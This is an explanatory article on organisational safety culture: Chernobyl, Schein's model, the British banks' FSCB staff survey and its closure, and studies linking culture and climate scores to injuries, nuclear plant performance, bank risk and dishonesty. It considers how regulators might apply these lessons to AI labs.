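# Safety culture in AI labs: measuring it, regulating it and holding executives to account

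## What is safety culture, and why would a regulator care about it in an AI lab?

Safety culture is the shared assumptions, priorities and habits that decide how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, profit or a launch date. Nuclear safety experts coined the term after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and it later spread to aviation, railways and hospitals. Bank regulators call the same idea risk culture when they apply it to financial risk and misconduct. People are now asking about safety culture in AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies make many of their decisions about a potentially dangerous technology out of public view.

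A regulator who wants a company to have a good safety culture has to find out whether it does, and act if it doesn't. For both jobs, it matters that culture grows out of how an organisation works and can't be installed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, takes this point from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who complained that engineers treat culture like an operating system. A company can copy the visible habits of a safe organisation and benefit little. For example, some companies appoint an official critic to argue against risky plans, but experiments on teams have found that this has limited effect when colleagues know the dissent is a formality.

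### Chernobyl and the first definition

On the night of 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine, still spinning after its steam supply had stopped, could power the pumps until the backup diesel generators started. They could not bring the reactor up to the planned power level, so they ran the test at a much lower one, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. The power surged within seconds and explosions destroyed the core.

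That August, Soviet experts presented their account to more than 500 specialists in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote it up in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The panel traced the root cause to the "human element" and concluded that nuclear plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as properly reviewed procedures. In the same paragraph it called for personal accountability, with one senior member of the operating staff holding complete authority and responsibility for the plant's safety.

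The panel first defined its new term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, "as an overriding priority". In practice this means a safety policy that overrides production targets and project schedules where necessary, and enough experienced staff to do safety work without undue haste. The panel recognised that nobody can observe an attitude, a difficulty that has followed the idea ever since, but it argued that attitudes produce tangible signs which an assessor can use to test them. It added that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. It expected every operator who read the definition to reply "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long list of questions for self-examination, which it did not want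 used as a yes/no checklist.

A year later, in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the panel drew on two new Soviet investigations and moved much of the blame for the accident from the operators to the reactor's design. Some of the actions it had reported as violations in 1986 had broken no rule. For instance, running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts was not banned at the time. The control rods had a flaw that could make the power rise at first when operators pushed them back in. Engineers had discovered this at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The panel now found a deficient safety culture among the designers, builders and regulators as well as at the plant, and described a regulatory regime too weak to counter the pressure for production.

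The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International attributes the false version to Soviet representatives trying to save face and protect their industry from sanctions, and credits the correction to specialists inside Moscow's own nuclear regulator. This matters to anyone hoping to judge a culture from outside, because hundreds of experts had spent a week putting written questions to the Soviet delegation. The advisory panel still found the delegation's explanation plausible and, as it later admitted, made no attempt to work out alternatives. Predictably, the error shifted blame from the people who had designed and approved the reactor to the people in the control room.

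### Schein's three layers

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, divides culture into three layers by how visible they are, which helps explain why a culture is so hard to understand from outside.

The surface level, which Schein calls artifacts, consists of what a visitor can see and hear, such as organisation charts, published documents, meetings and the way people talk to their bosses. In an AI lab, artifacts would include the safety framework, the lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The next level consists of the values that members profess, for example that the lab will not release a model until it understands the risks. The deepest level consists of assumptions so familiar that members no longer notice them. In an AI lab, one might be that delaying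 a release makes nobody safer because a rival will release something similar within weeks anyway.

Stated values and working assumptions can contradict each other for years. Schein gives the example of Hewlett-Packard, which preached teamwork and consensus while engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

A group forms an assumption when something its leader proposed seems to work so many times that people forget it was ever a proposal. Suppose an AI lab cuts a month of safety testing to two weeks to meet a launch date, and nothing bad happens. If the next few teams do the same, two weeks becomes the normal length of testing, and anyone who asks for a month looks odd. Schein says that groups tend to dismiss anyone who does not share a basic assumption as a foreigner or as crazy. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process at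 NASA the "normalization of deviance". Kroll and colleagues recount that a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather raised the risk of failure, but schedule and other pressures outweighed their warnings.

Schein also warns that artifacts are easy to observe but very hard to interpret, because observers fill the gaps with their own expectations. A visitor who thinks informality means sloppiness will see sloppiness in an informal office. Inspectors can correct for this by spending a long time inside the organization or questioning insiders closely, but both require access that a regulator may not have.

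### Culture and climate

Safety climate is what staff say about safety priorities at a given moment, which a questionnaire can capture. Schein counts climate as an artifact, meaning a product of the underlying culture. Suppose an AI lab surveys a thousand employees and 900 agree that "safety is a top priority here". Over the same year, its safety team asks six times for more testing before a launch, and all six launches go ahead on the planned date. This lab has an excellent safety climate, but its culture puts launch dates ahead of the safety team's requests for more testing. The survey result is still accurate and the staff are sincere, since they work with people who care about safety, they have read the safety framework, and each launch had its own good reason.

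Conversely, a lab full of demanding people who notice and complain about every shortcut might score worse than a complacent one.

*The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a well-known hospital survey, recommends the word climate for what questionnaires record, since surveys generally cannot measure other parts of culture, such as behaviour, values and competencies. Many people ignore this distinction. *Why is organisational culture important?*, a guidance page from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a climate survey as a "snapshot" and two sentences later promises that HSE's own climate questionnaire will deliver an objective measure of safety culture. *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* (Ellis, Falkland and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 51 definitions of safety culture and at least 220 surveys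 of culture or climate across industries. It still considers surveys worthwhile because they are quick, repeatable and usually anonymous, which helps staff who would not voice a worry openly. It recommends following a well-validated survey with interviews or focus groups.

### Why rules alone may not be enough

In some industries, a regulator can define "safe enough" and check it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures in aircraft at less than one per billion flight hours. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that no AI developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate. Instead, each set its tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which most outsiders could not interpret.

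A regulator also cannot simply require a lab to pass a test. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that small changes to a test's wording can shift a model's score significantly, and that nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. The UK's AI safety institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A rule that requires testing therefore leaves the important choices to the testers, including how long to look, how hard to push the model, and whether a strange result justifies a delay. A rule that applies only on public release also misses the earlier decision about whether the lab's own staff may use a new model for research and coding. Labs make these choices quickly and under pressure from competitors, and outsiders learn of them mostly from what the labs choose to report.

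A company can also follow good practice and then disregard what it learns. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department stress-tested its own models and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. Kroll and colleagues predict similar behaviour in AI companies, with safety reviewers who have no veto and launches that take precedence over fixes. Their evidence for this is thinner, since most of their detailed cases come from other industries.

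A government can rely on clear, enforced rules and leave culture to managers only as far as the rules can describe safe conduct in advance and inspectors can see whether it happened. Both are harder at AI labs than at aircraft makers. Chernobyl is fair evidence for relying on rules, since many of the requirements of a safety culture seem to have existed in Soviet regulations that nobody enforced. Better control rods would have helped as well.

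### What a regulator can do

A regulator has roughly three options. It can prescribe practices, assess the culture directly, or make named people answerable for it.

Prescribing practices means requiring such things as an independent safety team, a channel for speaking up (raising a concern inside the organisation, or outside it when that fails) or a record of who approved each release. An inspector can check all of these, but a firm may produce the documents and change nothing else, which sociologists call symbolic compliance. A practice can still work when leaders have bound themselves to it beforehand. To keep their services running, for example, large technology companies limit how much failure they will accept and delay new features when a service exceeds the limit. Executives can usually override the limit, but doing so has consequences and they must account for it afterwards. Kroll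 and colleagues add that companies accept this discipline because outages hurt them. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they argue, the commitment has to come from outside forces such as regulation.

To assess the culture, the regulator surveys and interviews staff, sits in on meetings and forms a judgement. Britain's railway inspectorate asked for a toolkit for this purpose after public inquiries into the Southall and Ladbroke Grove train crashes. The toolkit concentrates on leadership, two-way communication, employee involvement, learning, and attitudes to blame, according to HSE's *A review of the safety culture and safety climate literature*. This kind of assessment can get closer to Schein's bottom layer than any document check, but it depends heavily on the assessors' skill and on the candour of the people they talk to.

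Holding named people accountable targets an organisation's leaders. Schein argues that a group's assumptions begin as its leaders' beliefs, so a change in what leaders fear or want may in time change what everyone else takes for granted. But if executives fear blame, they and their staff could learn to keep bad news quiet. The most reliable organisations, as Kroll and colleagues describe them, make clear who decides, but they investigate failures to fix the system and do not treat punishing an individual as the main remedy.

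Banking has tried measuring culture, regulating it and holding executives to account for it. Since the financial crisis of 2008, regulators have written rules on bonuses and risk controls, and some supervisors, including the Dutch central bank, have examined behaviour in boardrooms. In Britain, an industry body called the Financial Services Culture Board surveyed bank staff every year from 2016 to 2022, and since March 2016 the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has made named executives answerable to regulators for their areas. Bank regulators have the advantage of being able to compare culture with a long record of losses, fines and customer complaints, whereas the AI harms that worry governments most have happened rarely or not at all.

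## How did British banks measure their culture, and what did they find?

In 2013 a parliamentary commission on British banking described "a culture where poor standards were often considered normal". It recommended a professional body run by the industry itself, and that November the chairs of the seven largest banks and building societies asked Sir Richard Lambert, a former editor of the Financial Times, to consult on one. This led to the Banking Standards Board, which opened in April 2015 and became the Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB) in 2021, when it began to admit financial firms from outside banking. According to *The FSCB has now closed*, a page on its website, member firms funded the body through fees, but people from outside the industry always held a majority of its board seats.

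The FSCB's main work was a yearly survey of bank staff. Like any questionnaire, it measured climate rather than the whole of a culture, but the FSCB took considerable care with the wording, the scoring and the comparisons between firms.

### Writing the questions

The FSCB started from nine characteristics it expected to find in any firm that serves its customers well: honesty, respect, openness, accountability, competence, reliability, responsiveness, resilience and shared purpose. Its chief executive, Alison Cottrell, told MPs at a Treasury Committee hearing that the list was a judgement call (*The work of the Banking Standards Board*, 2018). Her team left out integrity, for example, because they thought the nine together amounted to it.

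The FSCB then wrote 36 statements, between two and five for each characteristic, and asked staff to rate their agreement on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One of the honesty statements was "I believe senior leaders in my organisation mean what they say". One for accountability was "I see people in my organisation turn a blind eye to inappropriate behaviour". Under openness, staff rated whether they "would be worried about the negative consequences" for themselves if they raised concerns about the way the firm worked. These statements are hard to answer with a slogan, because an employee who sincerely believes that the bank cares about ethics may still have seen a colleague's misconduct go unpunished.

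The Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB) describes its precautions against careless or flattering answers in the user guide it deposited with the UK Data Archive. People tend to agree with survey statements, so nine of the 36 describe something bad, such as colleagues turning a blind eye. Each respondent saw the statements in random order, except for a few fixed ones at the start and end, and did not know which characteristic each belonged to. Most firms invited all their employees, while a few large ones invited a random sample. Staff followed a link to a page that looked the same at every bank, and the FSCB collected no names or email addresses.

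Afterwards it threw out the replies of anyone who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with all 36 statements. Someone who strongly agreed with everything would have said both that colleagues act ethically and that the firm rewards unethical behaviour. It also used cookies and repeated patterns of answers to look for people who had answered more than once.

Even with this care, the wording caused trouble. In 2016, 59% of staff agreed that they often felt under "considerable" pressure to perform. The FSCB decided that the word was too ambiguous, since some people could read it favourably, and changed it to "excessive" the next year. Agreement fell to 44%, and investment bankers went from being the most likely to report considerable pressure to the least likely to report excessive pressure. In the Banking Standards Board's *Annual Review 2017/2018*, the FSCB could not say how much of the drop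 came from the new word, so it declined to compare the two years on this statement. That was prudent, because changing one word may have moved the result by 15 points, more than the 11-point rise in staff's faith in their leaders' sincerity over the whole life of the survey.

### Turning answers into a score

For each statement the FSCB calculated a score from 0 to 100. It gave "strongly agree" a weight of 1, "somewhat agree" 0.75, a neutral answer 0.5, "somewhat disagree" 0.25 and "strongly disagree" 0, and reversed the weights for the nine negative statements, so that a higher score always meant a better answer. Suppose that 10% of a bank's staff strongly agree that their leaders mean what they say, 40% somewhat agree, 25% are neutral, 15% somewhat disagree and 10% strongly disagree. The score is

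100 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0) = 56.25, or about 56.

Averaging hides disagreement among staff. A bank where everyone is neutral scores 50, and so does a bank where half the staff strongly agree and half strongly disagree. The second bank plainly has a problem, perhaps a single bad division, while the first may only have bored employees. The FSCB also published the share of staff across the industry who gave each answer, so readers could see disagreement at that level, but a board that looked only at its bank's scores would miss disagreement among its own staff.

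The FSCB scored each characteristic by taking the plain average of its statements. It did the same for three themes that cut across the characteristics. The theme on speaking up combined the statement about fear of consequences with two others, that colleagues do not get defensive when challenged and that the respondent feels comfortable challenging a manager's decision. Between 2016 and 2019, answers to those two improved while fear of consequences hardly changed. A bank's score for speaking up could therefore rise even if just as many of its staff feared the consequences as before.

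The FSCB weighted each group's answers by its headcount to correct for uneven response rates. Suppose a bank has 8,000 branch staff, whose answers average 70, and 2,000 IT staff, whose answers average 50. If 800 people reply from each group, a plain average of the replies is 60. Weighting by headcount gives the branches four-fifths of the weight and raises the average to 66.

Each firm then received its own scores, with its rank and quartile among all participants, for the firm as a whole and for business areas such as retail banking or compliance. It did not learn which rival had which score. The FSCB withheld a comparison unless at least seven firms qualified for it, or five from 2020, so that nobody could work out a competitor's result. To qualify, a larger firm needed a margin of error of about seven points or less. That takes roughly 200 replies, whatever the bank's size.

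### Who replied

| Year | Replies | Response rate | Staff invited (rounded) | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 28,122 | 34% | 82,000 | 22 |
| 2017 | 36,268 | 34% | 106,000 | 25 |
| 2018 | 72,024 | 38% | 188,000 | 26 |
| 2019 | 81,664 | 42% | 195,000 | 29 |
| 2020 | 73,212 | 40% | 182,000 | 31 |
| 2021 | 45,689 | 35% | 130,000 | 24 |
| 2022 | 41,906 | 34% | 122,000 | 23 |

These are large numbers, but in every year most of the people invited did not respond. The Banking Standards Board argued in its 2017/2018 review that, because the margins of error were small, respondents' views were unlikely to differ from those of the whole workforce. But a margin of error accounts only for chance in a random sample, and here staff chose whether to answer. Staff who are afraid to raise a concern may also doubt that the survey is anonymous, in which case it understates fear. Aggrieved employees may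 be keener to reply than contented ones, which would make the survey overstate problems. Weighting by headcount doesn't solve this, because it corrects only for differences between departments and not for who replies within them.

Comparisons over time are safer, as long as the same sort of people keep replying.

### What the survey found

In the second survey, results improved on 25 of the 33 statements that the FSCB could compare between 2016 and 2017, and got worse on none. The findings were much the same when it excluded firms that had taken part in only one of the years. The share of staff who believed that senior leaders meant what they said rose from 62% to 70%, and the share who thought that leaders took responsibility when things went wrong rose from 58% to 65%. Most of the improvement came from retail and commercial banking, with almost none in investment banking. The FSCB warned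 repeatedly that two years of data were not enough to establish a trend.

In 2018 the average scores barely changed, although perceptions of leaders kept improving. In the Banking Standards Board's *Annual Review 2018/2019*, Cottrell called this surprising as well as disappointing, given how much time and money firms were spending on their cultures. The review suggested that firms might already have made the easiest improvements, that newer efforts might need longer to work, or that firms might have to work hard just to maintain their cultures in a changing industry. Scores barely changed again in 2019, and the Banking Standards Board (2020) added that they might have fallen without firms' efforts. It conceded that all these explanations might be wrong. It could not test them, because it had no comparable survey of another industry and no group of banks that had left their culture alone.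 It could have offered the same explanations if the programmes had done nothing.

The average stayed flat, but not every group of firms did. The largest banks kept their early gains, while scores at smaller firms, which had started higher on many questions, gradually fell.

The Financial Services Culture Board reported that in the final survey, in 2022, 73% of staff thought their leaders meant what they said and 68% thought their leaders took responsibility. The share who said colleagues did not get defensive when challenged had risen from 45% to 57%. Part of the later improvement came in 2020, when executives' standing with their staff rose during the banks' response to the pandemic. These figures alone do not show how far the gains in leadership scores reflect the personal accountability that regulators imposed on senior managers from March 2016, or whether high scores go with good conduct.

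Staff were less positive about how their banks treated customers. In 2016, 72% agreed that when their firm said it would do something for customers, it got done. This rose to 78% in 2021 and fell to 75% in 2022, a modest improvement over seven years for a body that defined a good culture as one that produces good outcomes for customers. Comparisons across the years need some caution because the industry averages were weighted by headcount, and several of the biggest banks had stopped taking part before 2022.

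### Fear and futility

The survey's findings on speaking up are the most useful for safety, since a firm can act on a problem only if someone mentions it. In 2017 more than a quarter of staff said they would worry about the consequences for themselves if they raised a concern. In 2019 the figure was 28%, little different from 2016.

When the FSCB asked staff in 2017 how they felt about raising concerns, 14% said that it would be held against them or that they did not trust the process to stay confidential. Another 14% thought that nothing would happen if they spoke up. The two problems need different remedies, because a more confidential hotline won't help people who expect the firm to ignore them.

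Some of those people were probably drawing on experience. In 2018 the Banking Standards Board asked staff whether they had wanted to raise a concern in the past year and, if so, whether they had raised it. Of those who had wanted to, 63% did. Of those who raised a concern, 40% felt that nobody had listened to them or taken them seriously, and another 19% were unsure. So about 26 of every 100 employees with a concern raised it and felt that someone had listened.

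In 2017 the FSCB also held 87 focus groups at 11 firms, with more than 750 employees, to find out why some parts of a bank scored better than others. Nearly all the groups from low-scoring areas described a culture of fear or blame. One said its firm had moved an employee to another department after the employee challenged a manager. Another described someone who raised a concern in a forum set up for that purpose and then suffered for it in a performance review. People in high-scoring areas talked more about leaders who consulted staff before changing things, and about knowing who was responsible for what. Some had stickers on their desks giving the phone numbers and duties of key contacts. Groups from high-scoring areas were about as likely as the others to mention bad consequences of speaking up, but they talked less often about being worried by them.

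Answers also varied between groups of staff. People in their first year at a firm were more positive on almost every statement than longer-serving colleagues. In 2022 line managers, and the executives subject to the new accountability rules, were more positive on most statements than other staff. That year 84% of White British respondents felt comfortable challenging their manager, against 74% of Asian and 72% of Black respondents. Women answered more favourably than men on most statements, but 21% of them said in 2019 that they saw colleagues ignoring bad conduct, compared with 15% of men. A board that judges its bank's culture by its own impressions is therefore relying on some of the people who view it most positively, which is a good reason to survey all staff.

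### Why the FSCB published no league table

The FSCB did not publish any individual bank's results because, it said, there is no single good culture against which to measure every firm. A village building society and a global investment bank might both treat their customers well but work very differently. "I don't think you can measure culture," Cottrell told the Treasury Committee. Her organisation measured how far staff saw the nine characteristics around them. It expected these characteristics to go with good results for customers, but had not yet shown that they did.

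The Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB) ranked firms on their scores but told each one privately where it stood, because it needed the banks' trust. For *Understanding Best Practice in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023), Daniel Beunza and Saeid Rahanjam of Bayes Business School interviewed 15 people connected with the FSCB as it was closing. One recalled having to convince banks that the exercise would not end in published rankings. Publication would also have given managers a reason to coax good answers out of their staff, which would have made the data less reliable.

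Membership was voluntary for similar reasons. Cottrell argued that a regulator with legal powers over culture could prescribe a culture, which she thought hopeless because every firm is different, or hold boards responsible for managing their own, which British regulators already did. The FSCB wanted to be what its chairman, Dame Colette Bowe, called a "critical friend". It would show a board uncomfortable results and leave it to act on them. Cottrell said some of the hardest conversations were with firms that had expected to be in the top quarter and were not, and that boards would not have such conversations in front of a regulator.

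Members seem to have used the results. An executive at one bank told Beunza and Rahanjam that the bank tracked its quartile from survey to survey, compared its divisions and sent human resources managers to ask questions where a division looked weak. Other members ran experiments with the FSCB's help, including a randomised trial at one bank. Beunza and Rahanjam report that interviewees saw greater awareness of culture as the biggest change in the industry. However, the interviewees were staff and board members of the FSCB and executives at member firms, and the FSCB arranged the interviews. Beunza had also trained the FSCB's team to analyse focus groups. He and Rahanjam describe their conclusions as merely indicative, and people who had left the FSCB in disappointment might have told them something else.

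MPs were more critical at the 2018 hearing. John Mann listed large fines for money laundering, market rigging and misleading investors, and told the witnesses that without legal powers they were "simply tinkering on the sidelines". Nicky Morgan, who chaired the committee, asked whether there should be a kind of league table, and Rushanara Ali asked whether banks feared the organisation enough. It also came out that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and TSB were not members. TSB had spent much of that year dealing with a failed move to a new computer system, which led to about 100,000 complaints. When Ali pressed for action on firms that refused to join, Bowe suggested that MPs ask the firms why.

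Mann's complaint was a little unfair, since the FSCB never claimed to punish anybody and the regulators had imposed the fines on his list. The secrecy is harder to defend from a regulator's point of view. The FSCB knew which banks had the most frightened staff, but each bank owned its report and decided whether to show it to its regulators.

### Why it closed

The arrangement also depended on banks wanting to stay, and several large ones left. Standard Chartered last took part in the survey in 2018, Barclays and Citi in 2019, NatWest and Santander in 2020, and Morgan Stanley in 2021. HSBC, Lloyds and Nationwide stayed to the end. The number of participating firms peaked in 2020, but that year's newcomers included small lenders such as Harpenden Building Society and Hodge Bank, and by 2022 firms were inviting over a third fewer staff than in 2019. The departures hurt the survey as well as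 the budget. From 2021 the FSCB had too few qualifying firms to give investment banks a benchmark for their investment banking staff.

In January 2023 the Financial Services Culture Board (2023) announced that it would close. It was solvent, but its projects took many months and it was not confident that its income would last the membership year. It did not name the banks that had left or give their reasons. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, paid tribute to the board in the FCA's *Statement on wind-up of FSCB* and agreed that the job was not done. He said the FCA would draw on the board's lessons while firms put into practice the Consumer Duty, new rules requiring them to aim for good outcomes for retail customers.

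The Lending Standards Board, a similar voluntary body that oversaw how lenders treated borrowers, soon closed too, and this time one bank explained why it had left. City AM's *Santander UK to quit lending standards body over risk of regulatory confusion* reports that Santander UK gave notice in 2024 because it thought the Consumer Duty and new rules on refunding fraud victims would supersede the voluntary standards. Financial Institutions News' *LSB closes after 15 years of independent oversight in financial services* reports that Britain's largest banks withdrew over 2024 and 2025. Smaller members then found it harder to justify taking part, with money tight and politicians calling for deregulation, and the board closed on 31 October 2025.

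## Do culture scores predict accidents or misconduct?

The FSCB expected banks with high scores to treat their customers well, but by 2018 it had not shown that they did. The evidence on workplace safety is better, because factories, hospitals and building sites count injuries, which researchers can compare with staff surveys. The surveys predict injuries weakly, and would probably do worse if pay or penalties depended on the answers. There is less evidence on banks, and the most useful study relies on records that supervisors already hold.

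### What a valid score must show

A regulator needs survey answers that change when, and only when, the culture changes. Even well-known surveys can fail to provide them. Economists treat national culture as slow to change, but Zanella (2024), in *The volatility of survey measures of culture and its consequences*, found that the link between some measures of it and economic output changed when the measures came from later rounds of the World Values Survey.

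People in the same workplace also need to answer more like each other than like people at other firms, or their average score does not describe anything they share. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, a study of 113 business units in three large banks, found that staff shared a view of their unit's risk culture in 95% of the units. Scores also differed between units of the same bank.

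Finally, the score has to correlate with later outcomes, and two problems can make this correlation misleading. The first is shared method, where the same questionnaire asks whether managers care about safety and whether the respondent has been hurt at work. A pessimistic employee may answer both questions negatively. The second is reverse causation. Someone who has just seen a colleague injured will think worse of the firm's safety, so a low score may reflect a past accident without predicting future ones.

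### Injuries at work

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled 90 studies from industries including steelmaking, fishing and hairdressing. They calculated the correlation between safety climate and accidents, which is 0 when the two have no relation and −1 when accidents fall exactly in step as scores rise. It was only −0.14 when they compared individuals, but −0.39 when they compared the average scores of whole groups. The gap is plausible because an individual's rating depends a lot on temperament and their injuries depend a lot on luck.

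If climate scores and accident rates both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.39 means that a workplace in the better half for climate has a probability of ½ + arcsin(0.39)/π, or about 63%, of also being in the better half for accidents. An inspector who used climate scores to decide which workplaces to visit would do better than chance but would still misjudge more than a third of the workplaces.

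The link does not seem to arise merely because the same staff report both climate and accidents. The group-level correlation was −0.42 where researchers took accidents from medical files or the records of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. It was −0.21 where staff reported their own accidents, although only two samples of groups did this. Reverse causation, in which accidents lower climate scores, is harder to rule out because most of the studies measured both at about the same time.

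Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, sorted studies by whether they measured safety climate or injuries first. A group's climate score had a correlation of −0.24 with its later injuries, and its injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with its later climate score. Since each predicts the other about equally well, a regulator may learn little from a low score after a run of accidents that the accident log doesn't already show. After allowing for chance, Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could lie anywhere from −0.65 to +0.18, depending on the workplace.

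The link between culture scores and injuries also weakened the longer the studies counted injuries after the survey, which they did for a little over nine months on average. A survey every three years would therefore miss a good deal.

Some questions predicted injuries much better than others. Staff's view of management's commitment to safety correlated at −0.30 with later injuries, and it was the only topic for which the link held across settings. Many questionnaires also asked how dangerous the job was, and the answers correlated strongly with past injuries. But Beus and colleagues argue that these questions don't measure safety climate at all, since firefighting is dangerous however well the fire service is run. Including them makes a survey look more valid than it is.

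### Nuclear plants

Most workplace injuries are small events such as falls and cuts. Besides injuries, nuclear operators track how well they control the reactor. That is closer to what a regulator would want to know about an AI lab, where a careless decision is unlikely to injure the person who makes it.

In the summer of 2010, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, invited about 100 randomly chosen workers at each of 63 sites, almost every operating plant in the country, to take a safety culture survey, and 48% replied. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared each site's average score with its safety performance that year and the next. Two of the three researchers worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the third for the Institute.

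The researchers first checked whether workers at the same plant agreed. Their published figures imply that differences between plants accounted for only about 6% of the variation in individual answers. One worker's answer therefore gave almost no information about the plant, but averaging about 46 replies gave a score with a reliability of roughly 0.73, just above the usual minimum of 0.7. Plants differed most clearly on management's commitment to safety and much less on willingness to raise concerns.

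These are some correlations between a plant's overall score and its performance. Results marked "n.s." are too weak to rule out chance.

| Measure of performance | Same year (2010) | Next year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings on identifying and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (n.s.) |
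| Concerns that staff reported to the regulator | −0.21 (n.s.) | −0.36 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (n.s.) | −0.31 |
| Rate of accidents that injured workers | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.25 (n.s.) |

Survey scores correlated significantly with six of the eleven measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only three measures were significant in both years. Morrow and colleagues also compared each of the survey's nine topics with every measure, making 220 correlations in all, so some of the significant ones will be due to chance. The correlations with 2011 are the most interesting, because trouble that year cannot have lowered scores in 2010. However, a plant that was badly run throughout would have had low scores in 2010 and trouble in both years, and the analysis did not adjust for earlier performance. Morrow and colleagues say that one round of a survey cannot establish cause.

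Accidents that injured workers, the outcome the workplace studies rely on, had no significant link with the overall culture score in either year. A plant can evidently be good at preventing falls and bad at running its reactor, or the reverse, so a low injury rate is poor evidence that a company has its larger hazards under control.

The nuclear survey also shows which questions to avoid. Nearly everyone agreed with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", which averaged 6.54 out of 7, and the answers predicted very little. Questions about whether people at the plant promptly reported problems were better predictors. Plants that scored badly on these had more staff take concerns to the regulator, both that year (−0.41) and the next (−0.48).

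### Bank failures and bad loans

Researchers at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics measured bank culture without asking staff about it. *Organisational culture and bank risk* (Suss, Bholat and colleagues, 2021) combines 20 indicators from six sources, most of them records that only a regulator can see. The researchers distrust surveys because staff may want to make a good impression, and because people who have spent years in a firm come to see its habits as normal.

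In *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness*, a summary on the Bank's staff blog, they explain what went into the score for each of 150 banks and building societies:

- the punctuality and accuracy of the bank's regulatory returns
- the mix of ages and genders among its senior staff
- the number, value and outcomes of customer complaints
- its appetite for risk, judged partly by how much extra capital supervisors had told it to hold
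- internal fraud, and the number of whistleblowers who had gone to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks

They put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1 and took a plain average.

They then compared this score with each bank's distance from insolvency, which economists call its z-score:

z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

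A bank's z-score is the number of standard deviations its return on assets would have to fall to wipe out its equity. A bank that earns 0.5% on its assets, with equity worth 6.5% of them and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points in its return, has a z-score of 14. Suss and colleagues found that an improvement of one standard deviation in a bank's culture score went with a 25% reduction in risk two years later, after allowing for the bank's size and balance sheet. Banks with culture scores two standard deviations below the average had a 50% higher risk of failure.

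Risky banks may attract reckless people, in which case risk would shape culture. To check for this, Suss and colleagues used an instrumental variable to isolate variation in culture that risk should not have caused, and also matched banks that were alike in other respects. Both checks supported the view that culture affects risk.

The result is still less impressive than it sounds. The z-score estimates how close a bank is to failing, and does not count actual failures. Some inputs to the culture score are also closely related to that outcome. Supervisors demand extra capital from banks they already think are risky, so the score partly reflects their opinion of a bank's risk, which should have some predictive power. The paper supports using a regulator's existing records more systematically, but it is weaker evidence that those records, combined, measure culture.

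It also gives the staff survey some indirect support. O'Connor's *Efficacy of staff surveys for measuring culture questioned* reports that the Bank's researchers found no overall improvement in British banking culture between 2014 and 2020. The FSCB's average scores were also flat in 2018 and 2019, although they came from the method the researchers call unreliable.

*Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila, 2018) used data on individual loans and found that banks whose cultures leaned towards aggressive competition approved more applications, lent to weaker borrowers and attached fewer protective conditions. These banks later lost more on their loans. Banks that emphasised control and safety did the opposite, and differences in business model did not explain the pattern.

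### Do bankers cheat?

The best-known evidence on dishonesty, as distinct from bad loans, is an experiment by Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly chose some of them to answer questions that reminded them of their jobs. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which results would earn them money. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest people win half their tosses on average, so a group that reports many more wins almost certainly includes liars.

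Employees who did not get the reminder were honest on average. Among those who got it, the excess of wins implied that about 26% had cheated. Employees were assigned at random, so dishonest people were equally likely to land in either group, and the difference can't come from such people choosing to work in banks. People in core business units cheated more than those in support units, but the reminder did not affect them more.

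Villeval (2014) noted in a commentary that the reminder might have worked by making people think about bonuses, competition or money, or about what their colleagues would do. Cohn and colleagues had tested these explanations and found evidence against each one. The same reminder also had no such effect on people in other professions. *Dishonest or professional behavior?* (Stöckl, 2015) still argued that the data allowed another interpretation.

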